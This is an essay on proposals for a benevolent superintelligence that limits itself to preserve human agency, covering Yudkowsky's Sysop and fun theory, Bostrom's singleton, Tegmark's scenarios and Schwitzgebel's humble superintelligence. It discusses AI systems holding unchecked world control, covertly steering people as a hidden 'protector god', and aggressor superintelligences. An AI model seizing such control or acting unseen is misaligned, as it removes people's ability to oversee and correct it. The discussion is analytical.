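# Benevolent superintelligence that limits itself so that people keep real agency

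## What it means for a superintelligence to hold back

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. None exists as of October 2026, but since 2001 a small number of writers have asked what a benevolent one should do. Several have answered that it should do much less than it could and let people keep deciding how their lives and societies turn out, even in matters where the machine would decide better. Proposed designs include a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise does not interfere, guardians that intervene only in emergencies, and a machine that improves the world once and then leaves it alone.

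Most work on the risks of advanced AI concerns machines that have the wrong aims or make mistakes. Proposals for restraint instead concern what a benevolent and competent machine should leave undone.

### The basic terms

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished two forms of superintelligence. The weak form is human thought at enormously higher speed, and the strong form is as far from human thought as a human is from a chimpanzee. Either could foresee and alter much more of the world than people can, so the question of restraint arises for both.

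A benevolent machine actually aims at people's good, rather than merely appearing to. Yudkowsky's word was "Friendly", by which he meant a set of behaviours and no particular inner mechanism. He summarized it as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". If "involuntary" applies to every item on the list, then even this very ambitious account leaves people free to keep something the machine would otherwise remove.

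Agency is people's ability to shape their future through their own choices. It requires counterfactual dependence, which means that the outcome would have been different if they had chosen differently. Someone whose options all lead to the same outcome can still choose, but has no agency over that outcome.

Restraint means choosing not to use a power one has to bring about something one considers good. For example, a machine shows restraint if it could talk a man out of a bad marriage and expects he would be happier for it, but keeps quiet. Declining to poison a reservoir is not restraint in this sense, because the machine never saw anything good in poisoning it.

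The last term is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, democratic or dictatorial, or a friendly superintelligence strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. It has no comparable power to check it, so any limits it observes in dealing with people are self-imposed.

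### Inability, obedience and indifference

Three other conditions are easily mistaken for restraint, because they also produce a machine that does little or leaves people alone.

A superintelligence that is unable to intervene looks identical from outside to one that chooses not to, until its confinement fails. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the future Tegmark calls "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. That machine doesn't intervene in the world because it is confined. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that depend on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since he expected them to work for a time and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force.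 If he is right, inability is at best a temporary substitute for restraint.

The enslaved god is also obedient, so whether its effects are good or bad depends on who controls it. It would carry out any order, including one to manage everybody's life. A restrained machine might have to refuse that order, even from a population that had grown tired of governing itself. Yudkowsky also observed that a sufficiently advanced machine could predict whatever its programmers would tell it, so hearing them would add no information. It would follow the instructions they would have given for valid reasons, whether or not they gave them. Such a machine could be perfectly obedient while no human made any decisions.

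Indifference is harder to tell apart from restraint, because an indifferent machine also leaves people alone, but only a restrained one gives up a result it values by doing so. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a case close to the line between the two. He imagines a Daoist superintelligence that regards humans much as a nature lover regards wild animals, valuing the untamed process and letting it take its "sometimes painful course". Jared Harris, commenting on the essay, objected that this attitude could turn into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the people who are part of it, or into steering them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The objection seems right, because a nature lover who watches a deer starve cares more about the forest than about the deer.

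A superintelligence can also be benevolent without holding back. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, the AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people living under it think this is a good thing.

### Why success at alignment leaves the question open

Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend. Suppose it succeeds completely, and a superintelligence wants what is good for people and knows how to bring it about. It then has a reason to act wherever it could make something better, which is nearly everywhere. The wish to help doesn't itself set a limit, so the reason applies to elections, careers, friendships and a child's homework as well as to wars and famines.

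Schwitzgebel traces the difficulty to standard consequentialist reasoning, which judges actions by their results. On this reasoning, anyone who calculates that outcome A is better than outcome B should ensure that A occurs. He writes that such reasoning tends to "implicitly make everyone a decider for the world". If one agent can bring about A alone, a single dissenter can impose it even when 99% of people think B is better. The damage is usually small among humans because few people can bring about anything large on their own, but a superintelligence could act on its ranking of outcomes every time.

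When a superintelligence decides something for people, they no longer decide it themselves. *Free to Optimize*, a 2009 essay in Yudkowsky's series on fun theory (his name for the study of what would make life worth living once people can remove hardship at will), compares this with ordinary help. A human helper cannot steer every part of another person's future, so the person being helped always has some room to make their own choices, but a much more powerful helper may leave them none.

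In the essay's example, a powerful AI forecasts that a certain person, left alone, will make $999,750. It wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250. On one way of counting, he earned 99.975% of the money himself. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, his work made no difference to the total, because he would have had $1,000,000 even if he had done nothing. Suppose a second AI instead gives him $1,000,000 regardless of what he earns, and he makes $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. The second AI gave four thousand times as much, yet every dollar he earned added to his total. The size of a gift is therefore a poor guide to how much agency it takes away, which depends on what the giver would have done if the person had chosen differently.

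For some goods, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI provides them. The essay concedes that someone trying to cure cancer should not mind whether he or the AI finds the cure, as long as it is found. Yudkowsky had earlier made much the same point about a perfectly Friendly traffic controller, which sends cars down whichever side of the road causes fewer accidents. Restraint in such cases would lead to more deaths without protecting anything people want. The argument for holding back applies only where doing something oneself is part of what makes it worth having, and much of the disagreement among the designs is about how much of life is like that.

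In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that a successful AI would have to decide which future to bring about, how much of it to leave open, and whether to acquire its power at all. He thought it should acquire that power, and at full speed. In his view, humans rightly fear power in human hands because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, but the same fear is not warranted for minds in general. He added that his conclusion held only if humans alone are corruptible by power. The machine favoured in the earliest writing on the subject is therefore very powerful but uses its power narrowly.

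### How the idea developed

In June 2001 Yudkowsky described the first of these designs, the Sysop, a superintelligence that runs beneath society like an operating system and blocks only forbidden acts. Bostrom supplied the more general term "singleton" a few years later. The fun theory essays of 2008 and 2009 shifted the emphasis from what a machine must prevent to what it must leave for people to do; *Free to Optimize* suggested giving people a world with better rules and not meddling afterwards. Two of the twelve scenarios in Tegmark's 2017 book involve restraint: a gatekeeper that exists to prevent a second superintelligence, and a protector god that helps in secret. In 2023 an objection came from republican political philosophy, a tradition unconnected with any party, which holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power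 is never used. On this account a friendly superintelligence would dominate people simply by being able to interfere. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports a reply by the philosopher Luck, who argues that if such an arrangement is bad, the loss of freedom is not what makes it bad, provided the agent responsible gives people as much freedom as possible and interferes only for the right reasons. Schwitzgebel's essay of January 2026 proposed a superintelligence that is humble about its own judgement, cautious, and unwilling to act without the support of others.

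### How the designs differ

The table compares the designs by what the machine may act on, how often it acts, whether people know it is there, whether it stays, and what keeps it restrained.

| Design | Acts on | How often | Do people know? | Does it stay? | What keeps it restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Forbidden acts, and requests within the rules | Whenever someone attempts or asks | Yes, though it may be unobtrusive | Yes | Its values, plus its forecast of results |
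| Bostrom's discreet singleton | Background conditions such as security | Continuously | Hardly | Yes | Its chosen way of operating |
| Gatekeeper | Attempts to create another superintelligence | As little as necessary | Not specified | Yes | A goal of minimal interference |
| Protector god | Human happiness | Whenever it can do so unnoticed | Many doubt it exists | Yes | The need to preserve a feeling of control |
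| World with improved rules | The rules the world runs on | Once | They know the rules | No meddling afterwards | The stability of the rules |
| Humble superintelligence | Anything, in small steps | Seldom, with pauses | Yes | Yes | Self-doubt and the need for support |

A superintelligence with a narrow task can still have wide effects. The gatekeeper has the smallest task in the table, but Conn's summary describes technological progress under it as "forever stymied", because it must block whatever leads towards a rival superintelligence. The Sysop forbids more kinds of act, including killing, taking more than one's share of the solar system's resources, and upgrading someone's mind against their will. But it also does whatever people ask within those rules, so they might have far more options than under the gatekeeper.

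How often a machine acts affects whether people can plan around it. *Free to Optimize* observes that nobody prays to gravity to spare their airplane. People learn how gravity works, see that it has no exceptions, and build accordingly. If a machine decides each case separately, people have a reason to petition it, and their best strategy may be to please it.

People who count on rescue may stop exerting themselves, and a hidden helper avoids this problem. Bostrom thought a superintelligent singleton could be virtually undetectable in daily life. Yudkowsky likewise imagined an interface that stays transparent until its user tries to turn a piece of matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. He mocked the picture as a child's fantasy, but his point was that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". The protector god goes further than these unobtrusive enforcers by concealing itself.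 This protects people's feeling of being in control, but *Free to Optimize* argues that people may want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

A superintelligence that stays can deal with dangers nobody foresaw, but people must live with its power indefinitely. Bostrom warned that a singleton might be perpetually stable, and that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. If the machine leaves, people no longer face this danger, but they also lose its protection.

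The entries in the last column differ in strength. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to adopt the Sysop role only if it predicted good results, rather than have programmers make the role a fixed requirement. The machine was to drop the role if someone showed that a single enforcer was unnecessary or made things worse. Its restraint therefore depends on its forecasts. Schwitzgebel's machine holds back because it doubts its own forecasts. He compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue an undergraduate about Kant but still accepts that the undergraduate may be right.

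## Fun theory: why a good future might need real challenge and choice

All the designs for a restrained superintelligence assume that people lose something when a wiser decision-maker makes their decisions for them, even if it decides well. Fun theory is the most detailed attempt to work out what they lose. Yudkowsky developed it in a series of essays between December 2008 and January 2009. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the series, lists questions such as how much fun the universe can hold and whether people will ever run out of it. The questions are playfully worded but bear on serious arguments. Opponents of longer lifespans regularly argue that people would get bored, and George Orwell was among the critics who complained that authors could not imagine a utopia anyone would want to live in.

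Yudkowsky defines fun in such a way that a person can have less of it without feeling any difference. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, recommends judging a utopia by an ordinary day in the life of someone who has lived there for a while. A poor peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but he might enjoy living there much less after two months. Yudkowsky ran no experiments and instead asks readers what they would want on reflection, so his conclusions have little force for people who reflect and want something else.

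### Challenge, strength and novelty

*High Challenge* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games require effort too, so future players will presumably have software to get them past the hard parts, with one programmer making the game harder while another makes it easier. If players only wanted gold and experience points, it would be simpler to make the game easy from the start, and simplest to show them a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. Hardly anyone would want to play that, so the effort must have been part of what they enjoyed. Yudkowsky concludes that progress should replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than abolish work.

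He separates three-dimensional goals, which are about the state of the world at one moment, from four-dimensional goals, which are about a process over time. "Nobody has cancer" is three-dimensional, so it doesn't matter who finds the cure. People are finished with a goal like this once they reach it, which means it can't give them something to live for indefinitely. He thinks people need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve for that.

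One reader objected that a snapshot of the world already contains whatever was valuable about people's past, because their memories are physically stored in their brains. Yudkowsky's example of a running race suggests an answer. He thinks it matters that the other runners are real, that the winner could have lost, and that she ran on her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". Two people could have the same memory of winning even if only one of them had run. By "could have lost", he means that no outside agent had chosen the winner, not that the laws of physics left the result open.

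*31 Laws of Fun* summarizes a related essay, *Living By Your Own Strength* (22 December 2008), by contrasting hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and played their own music, with imagined utopias, which tend to offer buttons that do more and more in ways their users understand less and less. Yudkowsky would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they know how to build. He wants life in a good future to make people more capable over time. A reader commenting on a repost of *Living By Your Own Strength* objected that our ancestors divided their labour, so they may not really have lived by their own strength. The correction seems fair, but a hunter who relied on a basket-weaver usually had something to offer in return, while people who rely on a superintelligence may have nothing it needs.

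A good future may also need novelty. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. He proposes that an activity is boring when it no longer teaches you anything. He exempts breathing, because it supports everything else, and very general activities such as thinking, because they leave room for endless variety. Between these extremes, he thinks people should keep meeting things they haven't already learned, which would rule out replaying one level of a video game with slightly different colours.

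Some of his readers doubted that this describes most people. One wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car or a promotion mainly for the status. Another contrasted people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked whether the first group should get an equal share of resources. A third replied that even lives that seem repetitive change a good deal from year to year, and that people would find the true repetition of a video game unbearable. If tastes differ this much, a superintelligence that arranged ever harder challenges for everyone would impose one group's idea of a good life on the rest.

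### Humans in the Culture

The Culture is a fictional civilization in the novels of Iain M. Banks, and Yudkowsky treats it as the benchmark for other utopias. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run its ships and population centres. Its human citizens don't need money, stay healthy for about four hundred years, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. According to a passage of Banks that Yudkowsky quotes in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources is the wish not to feel useless. The Culture responds by intervening in less advanced civilizations for their own good.

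Yudkowsky finds several faults with the Culture. Its citizens play very complicated games, but the results don't have a lasting effect on their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. They don't become more intelligent with age.

His main complaint is about the Minds themselves, which he explains through C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan musters the armies and defeats her himself. Without him, the children could have led the armies. The Minds overshadow the humans of the Culture in the same way. The humans' good works don't solve the problem, because a Mind could do them faster and better, and because eventually no one will be left to rescue.

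Yudkowsky asks whether readers who could have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around would prefer to remain the main characters. If they would, then even a perfectly restrained superintelligence could take something from people by being a superior member of their society. Laws against meddling, which an imagined opponent in the essay suggests, would not address this concern. Yudkowsky suggests either keeping such beings away from people's "playing field" or giving people a different emotional makeup. He also thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, be one that its makers know to be nonsentient, with no experiences of its own, partly because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind. Humans could then grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and decide later what other minds to create.

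One reader raised a difficulty with this plan. If people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will then live beside a vastly superior former human. Preventing this means limiting how fast people may improve themselves, and the reader found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready. Another reader argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, because without them ambitious people would eventually overthrow an arrangement that benefits everyone. Both objections suggest that keeping people on equal terms would take a powerful enforcer.

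Yudkowsky may also underrate how useful people can be to one another when machines are better at everything. A reader of *High Challenge* recalled a Culture character who waits tables and cleans up in a café. Machines could do the job, but he likes serving people. If some of his customers want a person to serve them, a Mind can't replace him.

### Two dangers of help

*Free to Optimize* discusses what a powerful helper does, while the essay on the Culture discussed the helper's presence. Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean steering the future towards outcomes one prefers. Living by your own strength means steering your own future and understanding at least part of how your actions lead to their results. A helper is then another agent steering your future in roughly the direction you would have chosen.

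Help of this kind can be so strong that it removes the link between your choices and the outcome you wanted. It can also be so reliable, or seem so reliable, that you stop making an effort. Yudkowsky illustrates this with children who have a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. They could still do plenty, but some of them lack a strong enough reason to do it. He adds that not every such child turns out badly, and that genes matter as well as upbringing.

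A helper could keep people trying by hiding its help, as the protector god does, but they still wouldn't be steering their own lives. Yudkowsky adds that pretending no rescue would come didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. The helper could instead alter people so that they keep working no matter how much help they expect. Yudkowsky prefers to look first for changes to people's surroundings.

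### The $250 gift

In the essay's example, a man earns $999,750. One AI gives him $250 to bring his total to $1,000,000, while another gives him $1,000,000 whatever he earns. The essay's dialogue adds an AI that can give only $250 and one that gives $1,000,000 because it wants him to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The table shows what he would have under each policy if he earned different amounts, assuming that the AI always predicts his earnings correctly.

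| The AI's policy | Gift if he earns $999,750 | Total if he earns nothing | Total if he earns $500,000 | Total if he earns $999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make up any shortfall below $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give $250, the most it can | $250 | $250 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| Bring the total to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

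Suppose he earns $999,750, as the AI predicted. The first and second policies would then look the same to an observer, since both give him $250 and bring his total to $1,000,000. But his work makes nearly all the difference under the second policy and none under the first. The third and fourth policies also look the same from outside, but his earnings can change the result only under the third.

One speaker in the dialogue rejects this analysis. By the time the man starts work, the AI has handed over $250 and left. If he now did nothing, he would have only $250, so the speaker argues that the outcome clearly depends on him. The other speaker replies that the AI chose the gift by predicting his decision. If he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given him the full $1,000,000.

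The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing a small sum. It has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Some people take both boxes because the contents can no longer change. Others take only the closed box because people who do so end up rich. The speaker who thinks the $250 takes away the man's agency reasons like the people who take one box, and that reasoning seems right here. If the AI never predicts wrongly, nobody ever takes its $250 and then does nothing. So the man has no real influence over his total, even though someone who did that would end up with only $250. He would have some influence if the AI's predictions were less accurate.

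The essay also answers the worry that physics determines everyone's future anyway. A person is part of the physical world, and their decision is one of the steps by which physics produces the result. An AI that reviews the possible outcomes and selects one before the person acts makes that step irrelevant.

The first speaker points out that the man would then have to care about the exact reasoning behind a gift as well as its size and effects, which makes it hard for any AI to know how to help him. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks people may care how they get a million dollars, and that an AI should respect that preference. Readers suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less, and one added that differences in the outcome should be proportional to differences in his actions. This test seems better because it needs only the information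 in the table, not an account of how the AI thinks. Two machines that would act identically in every case then count as equally intrusive, even if they reason differently.

The level at which the AI steps in also matters. If the man earned $1,200,000, the AI that makes up shortfalls would give him nothing, and he would keep all of his earnings. The guarantee removes his influence over how much money he ends up with only below $1,000,000, but that range includes everything he was likely to earn. A guarantee against starvation would remove much less of his influence. Choosing whether to work or idle would also still change how he lives, even if he had a million dollars either way.

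Giving people large sums on fixed terms, much like a trust fund, avoids the danger that their choices stop mattering, but it makes them more likely to stop trying. Someone who already has $1,000,000 may not bother to earn another million. Because such gifts don't fully solve the problem, Yudkowsky proposes changing the rules of the world instead.

### Rules that people can plan around

*Free to Optimize* opens with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds courts to follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky long thought it was mere reverence for the past, since later judges know more and ought to decide better. He then learned that its purpose is predictability. People can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how a court will treat them. A judge who found the ideal outcome for each case would make such planning harder.

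His proposal for a world with better rules applies the same idea more widely. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that a good initial choice of rules should replace tailored interventions. Yudkowsky offers this as a minimum standard, without claiming it is the best possible form of help, so anyone who proposes an alternative should show that it is at least as good.

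He acknowledges that existing legal systems fall well short of this because no one can know all the regulations. A commenter on the essay suggests that one person should be able to read the complete law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

Another reader doubted that the improved rules could be simple. The law of gravity is simple in physics, but "nobody dies by accident" is not, because physical laws don't refer to people or accidents. Applying such a rule might require an intelligence, and people would then live under an alien mind that only looked like a law of nature. The reply was that judges also think in complicated ways, yet other people can predict their decisions because they think in similar ways. This answers part of the worry. A superintelligence could think at enormous length to find a rule that people can easily follow. But if the rule contains a word like "harm",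 something still has to decide what counts as harm in each new case, and any system of enforced rules will have this problem.

Keeping the rules stable is demanding too. A reader of *High Challenge* who had played an online game for about a year noticed that a very efficient way of doing things counts as an invention in the real world but as cheating in a game. The laws of nature stay the same however cleverly people use them, but game developers change the rules when players find a trick they hadn't planned for. A superintelligence that kept revising its rules in this way would again be steering people's lives. To avoid this, it would have to accept some uses of the rules that it regretted.

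Offering help that people can refuse would not be enough either. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that an available shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to someone who never takes it, and that telling people truths they have yet to discover doesn't always help them. It also warns against surrounding people with dangerous temptations they must resist all their lives.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

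Other philosophers have asked whether life would have a point if machines met every need, and they disagree about whether the machines would have to limit their help.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known test of whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime in it because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank achieves neither. Yudkowsky takes the same position in *High Challenge*, where he says that people may care whether the person they love is real or a convincing chatbot without consciousness, even if they would never find out.

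A benevolent superintelligence need not deceive anyone in this way. The man who receives $250 has real money, and his friends can be real too, but he lacks influence over the result. His situation is closer to Nozick's less famous "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever results you would have produced yourself. Nozick objected that such machines live our lives for us.

People who think only inner experience matters will not accept either example. They can say we refuse the experience machine because we are attached to the lives we have, or because we don't trust the machine to work. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to dissolve into "orgasmium", matter arranged purely to feel pleasure, once nobody else needed help. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky answers that he doesn't want to become a "happy blob". That explains why a superintelligence shouldn't turn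 Yudkowsky into one, but it gives the reader no reason to change his mind. A superintelligence that withheld help to preserve agency would deprive someone like that reader of something he values and give him nothing he values in return.

Bernard Suits was much more optimistic about a world without necessary work. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines machines that people operate by telepathy, and goods so plentiful that yachts and diamonds are "as easily plucked from the environment as breadfruit is in Tahiti" (quoted in Face to Face Games). People there would spend their lives playing games. Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible. On this account, people don't need hardship to have something difficult to do, because they can agree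 on obstacles.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits never makes clear what these games would be like, so we can't tell whether they would keep people from getting bored. Yudkowsky would object even to excellent games. He writes in *31 Laws of Fun* that playing one great video game after another does not make a life story, because the episodes have no long-term consequences. But Suits's definition doesn't rule out a game that lasts for decades and changes its players' friendships and reputations, so he and Yudkowsky may disagree about which games to play.

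People who play games now provide a little evidence. One commenter on *High Challenge* said he was fairly wealthy, quite fit and able to choose almost any entertainment, yet he had spent more than a thousand hours over three years playing *World of Warcraft*. He credited its clear goals, visible progress and steadily earned rewards. Other players grew tired of the game once progress became repetitive. These accounts show that unnecessary effort can hold some people's interest for years, but they are far from showing that it could sustain a life of several centuries.

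In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a more extreme world than Suits did. According to *Book Review*, he calls most earlier utopias "shallow" because they still have problems and only handle them better. He asks what would happen if there were no problems at all, and people could change their material surroundings as easily as the wallpaper on a computer. In such a world, technology would threaten the point of leisure as well as work. Someone who wanted to understand chemistry could have the knowledge placed directly in her brain, so she would not need to study. Bostrom thinks some purposes could survive even this. People could set themselves goals that they could reach only through their own effort, or could have reasons to act that come from other people. For example, a friend might want a poem that you wrote yourself, even if a machine could write a better one.

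If Suits and Bostrom are right, people could keep a sense of purpose by limiting themselves, while a superintelligence remained fully available to anyone who wanted it. Golf also gives some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's claim that an available shortcut spoils a challenge, since few golfers mind knowing that they could carry the ball to the hole.

Choosing not to use a superintelligence works less well when people share an outcome. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem without help can't stop someone else from asking the superintelligence for the proof, and once the proof is public, the problem is solved for both of them. A town that wants to settle its own affairs has the same problem if one resident can ask the superintelligence to do it. People can keep these challenges only if everyone agrees not to ask or the superintelligence declines to answer. This is a clearer reason for the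 superintelligence to limit itself than the fear that individuals would get bored.

### Changing people instead of the world

If people need challenge only because their brains evolved to need it, a superintelligence could remove the need by making people immune to boredom, or happy to be overshadowed by greater minds. Yudkowsky lists the second change among his own remedies for the Culture, so he can't regard all such alterations as absurd.

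He argues against removing boredom altogether. Any agent with a goal has to divide its effort between searching for better methods and using the best one it has found. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips, which would look for better ways to make them as long as the search was useful, then repeat the best method indefinitely without minding. Humans probably acquired boredom because it made them explore, but they now value novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Making them immune to boredom would stop them complaining about a monotonous life without giving them the variety they had wanted.

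He does allow for smaller changes. *In Praise of Boredom* describes a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees that it has been running the same routine all along. A mind that can edit itself could reasonably decide not to be bored by that. *31 Laws of Fun* generally advises considering changes to the environment first and then preferring small mental changes to large ones, because brains are too complicated for people to foresee what a large change would be like.

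These arguments are strongest against a superintelligence that alters people on its own initiative. It would choose what people want as well as what they get, which leaves them with even less agency than the man with the $250. The arguments are much weaker when a person has thought carefully about boredom and asks to be rid of it, because Yudkowsky's theory rests on what people want on reflection.

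### Whether praise of struggle excuses hardship

Yudkowsky intended fun theory to counter excuses for suffering, and he presents it partly as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. He argues that even if we grant that freedom and self-reliance matter, the present world doesn't look designed to provide them. But fun theory could easily become a more sophisticated version of the claim that suffering builds character, which a sceptic may suspect people make because they can't get rid of suffering.

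*31 Laws of Fun* suggests that under such a design, mistakes could still hurt, but the penalties would be more proportionate. Someone might get a painful blister from a hot stove, but would not spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair because he looked away for two seconds. People might still feel pain, but none of it would be endless or unendurable. Yudkowsky leaves open whether it would be better to abolish pain completely. How much suffering a restrained machine should tolerate is a separate question from whether people need challenge.

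*Visualizing Utopia*, an essay on the Cold Takes blog, suggests that readers list things they consider plainly bad, such as disease and hunger, and then imagine the present world without them. Its own list includes violence but leaves out martial arts, because the fighters have agreed to the rules. The essay also reports a survey on fictional utopias in which people agreed much more readily about individual features than about complete visions of society. A superintelligence that started from such a list could remove a great deal of misery without deciding what anyone's life should be like.

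One way to judge hardships that are harder to classify is to ask whether people would add them to a world that didn't have them. People invent marathons and difficult video games, and they climb mountains when they could take a helicopter, but nobody would invent malaria. Losing an election or being turned down by someone you love is harder to classify, because few people would choose the experience, but preventing it would mean overriding the voters or the person who said no. Yudkowsky thinks people should keep needing one another, and he warns in particular against giving them perfect artificial partners. He also tells writers of utopian fiction that life will never be boringly easy for their characters "so long as they can make things difficult for each other".

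## The Sysop: one layer of enforced rules

Any superintelligence that leaves people free to compete and to disappoint one another must either allow or prevent killing and enslavement. The Sysop would prevent them. The name is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. Yudkowsky (2000) defended the idea in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Yudkowsky's fullest account came a year later in *Creating Friendly AI*, whose glossary calls the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

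### How it would work

An operating system controls how a computer's programs use its hardware. It normally gives programs the memory they request, but if one tries to write over another's memory, it blocks the attempt and reports an error. The Sysop would do the same for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. People could do anything they liked with matter they controlled, except use it against someone else without that person's consent. If they tried, the action would fail and they would get an "illegal operation" error. Such a society would hardly need courts or prisons for violent crime, because the Sysop would prevent it.

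Yudkowsky imagined the change happening quickly. The first friendly superintelligence would develop nanotechnology, become the Sysop and spread tiny machines across the Earth. It would then let everyone choose whether to upload, which means having their mind run on a computer instead of a brain, or stay on Earth, either for good or while they thought about it. Regardless of wealth, everyone who uploaded would receive one six-billionth of the Solar System, since there were about six billion people at the time.

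Minds that run on computers could copy themselves. If the Sysop redivided the Solar System whenever a new mind appeared, people might make so many copies within seconds that everyone's share became tiny. Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop divide everything once and then keep track of who owns what. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. Someone who owned a thousand of these minimum portions could create 999 new minds and keep one portion. Each new mind would be secure but couldn't create others until it acquired more resources, so people alive at the division would have a lasting advantage over everyone who came later. Yudkowsky offered the scheme only to show that the problem has a solution, and he thought resources might be so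 plentiful that nobody would need such a scheme.

Communities could add their own rules to the Sysop's. Yudkowsky called these "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that run on the real one, although he doubted that the future would look so familiar. If a community's rules allowed its members to create and abuse another conscious being, the Sysop would intervene.

People who stayed biological would also keep their rights. Yudkowsky called them "pedestrians" and thought it fair to leave them the Earth if enough people wanted to stay, since the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass. The Sysop would still be present there, though he hoped it would be unobtrusive, to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it.

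Nobody could escape the Sysop by moving. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, a discussion on the Extropians' list in March 2001, Justin Corwin asked why he couldn't leave its territory. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that a starship would have to be made of matter from the Solar System, all of which the Sysop would already control, and that the ship's tools would produce more Sysop-controlled matter at the next star. He thought unmodified biological bodies could probably be free of the Sysop, but not anything people might use to travel.

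### The sequence argument

Yudkowsky's two arguments for a single layer start from a question that Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* leaves unanswered. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds. The polises are independent and peaceful, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why everyone stopped fighting merely because they had become free, immortal and rich. One aggressor is enough to start a war. Nobody knows whether the most advanced weapons would defeat the most advanced defences, so Yudkowsky gives one argument for each possibility.

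In one scenario, attackers have the advantage and every AI that reaches superintelligence becomes the operating system of its own polis. People could choose whichever polis they liked. But new superintelligences would keep arriving, and eventually one would be an aggressor. It would consume everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares these arrivals to turning over cards until you reach the ace of spades.

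If each superintelligence has a probability *p* of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance that a group of *n* contains no aggressors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we take the card comparison literally, *p* is 1/52, so each superintelligence has about a 98% chance of being safe. The chance that all members of a group of 100 are safe is (51/52)^100, or about 14%. The chance drops below half once the group reaches 36.

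Yudkowsky did not estimate *p*, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that each one is an aggressor | No aggressors among 10 | No aggressors among 100 | No aggressors among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 52 | 82% | 14% | About 1 in 270 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The chance of avoiding an aggressor approaches zero if new superintelligences keep appearing and *p* stays the same, however small *p* is. A civilization could prevent this only by limiting the number of superintelligences or by making later ones much safer. The calculation also assumes that they go wrong independently. If all 100 were copies of one design, they would probably be all safe or all dangerous, and the chance of having no aggressors would be closer to 98% than to 14%.

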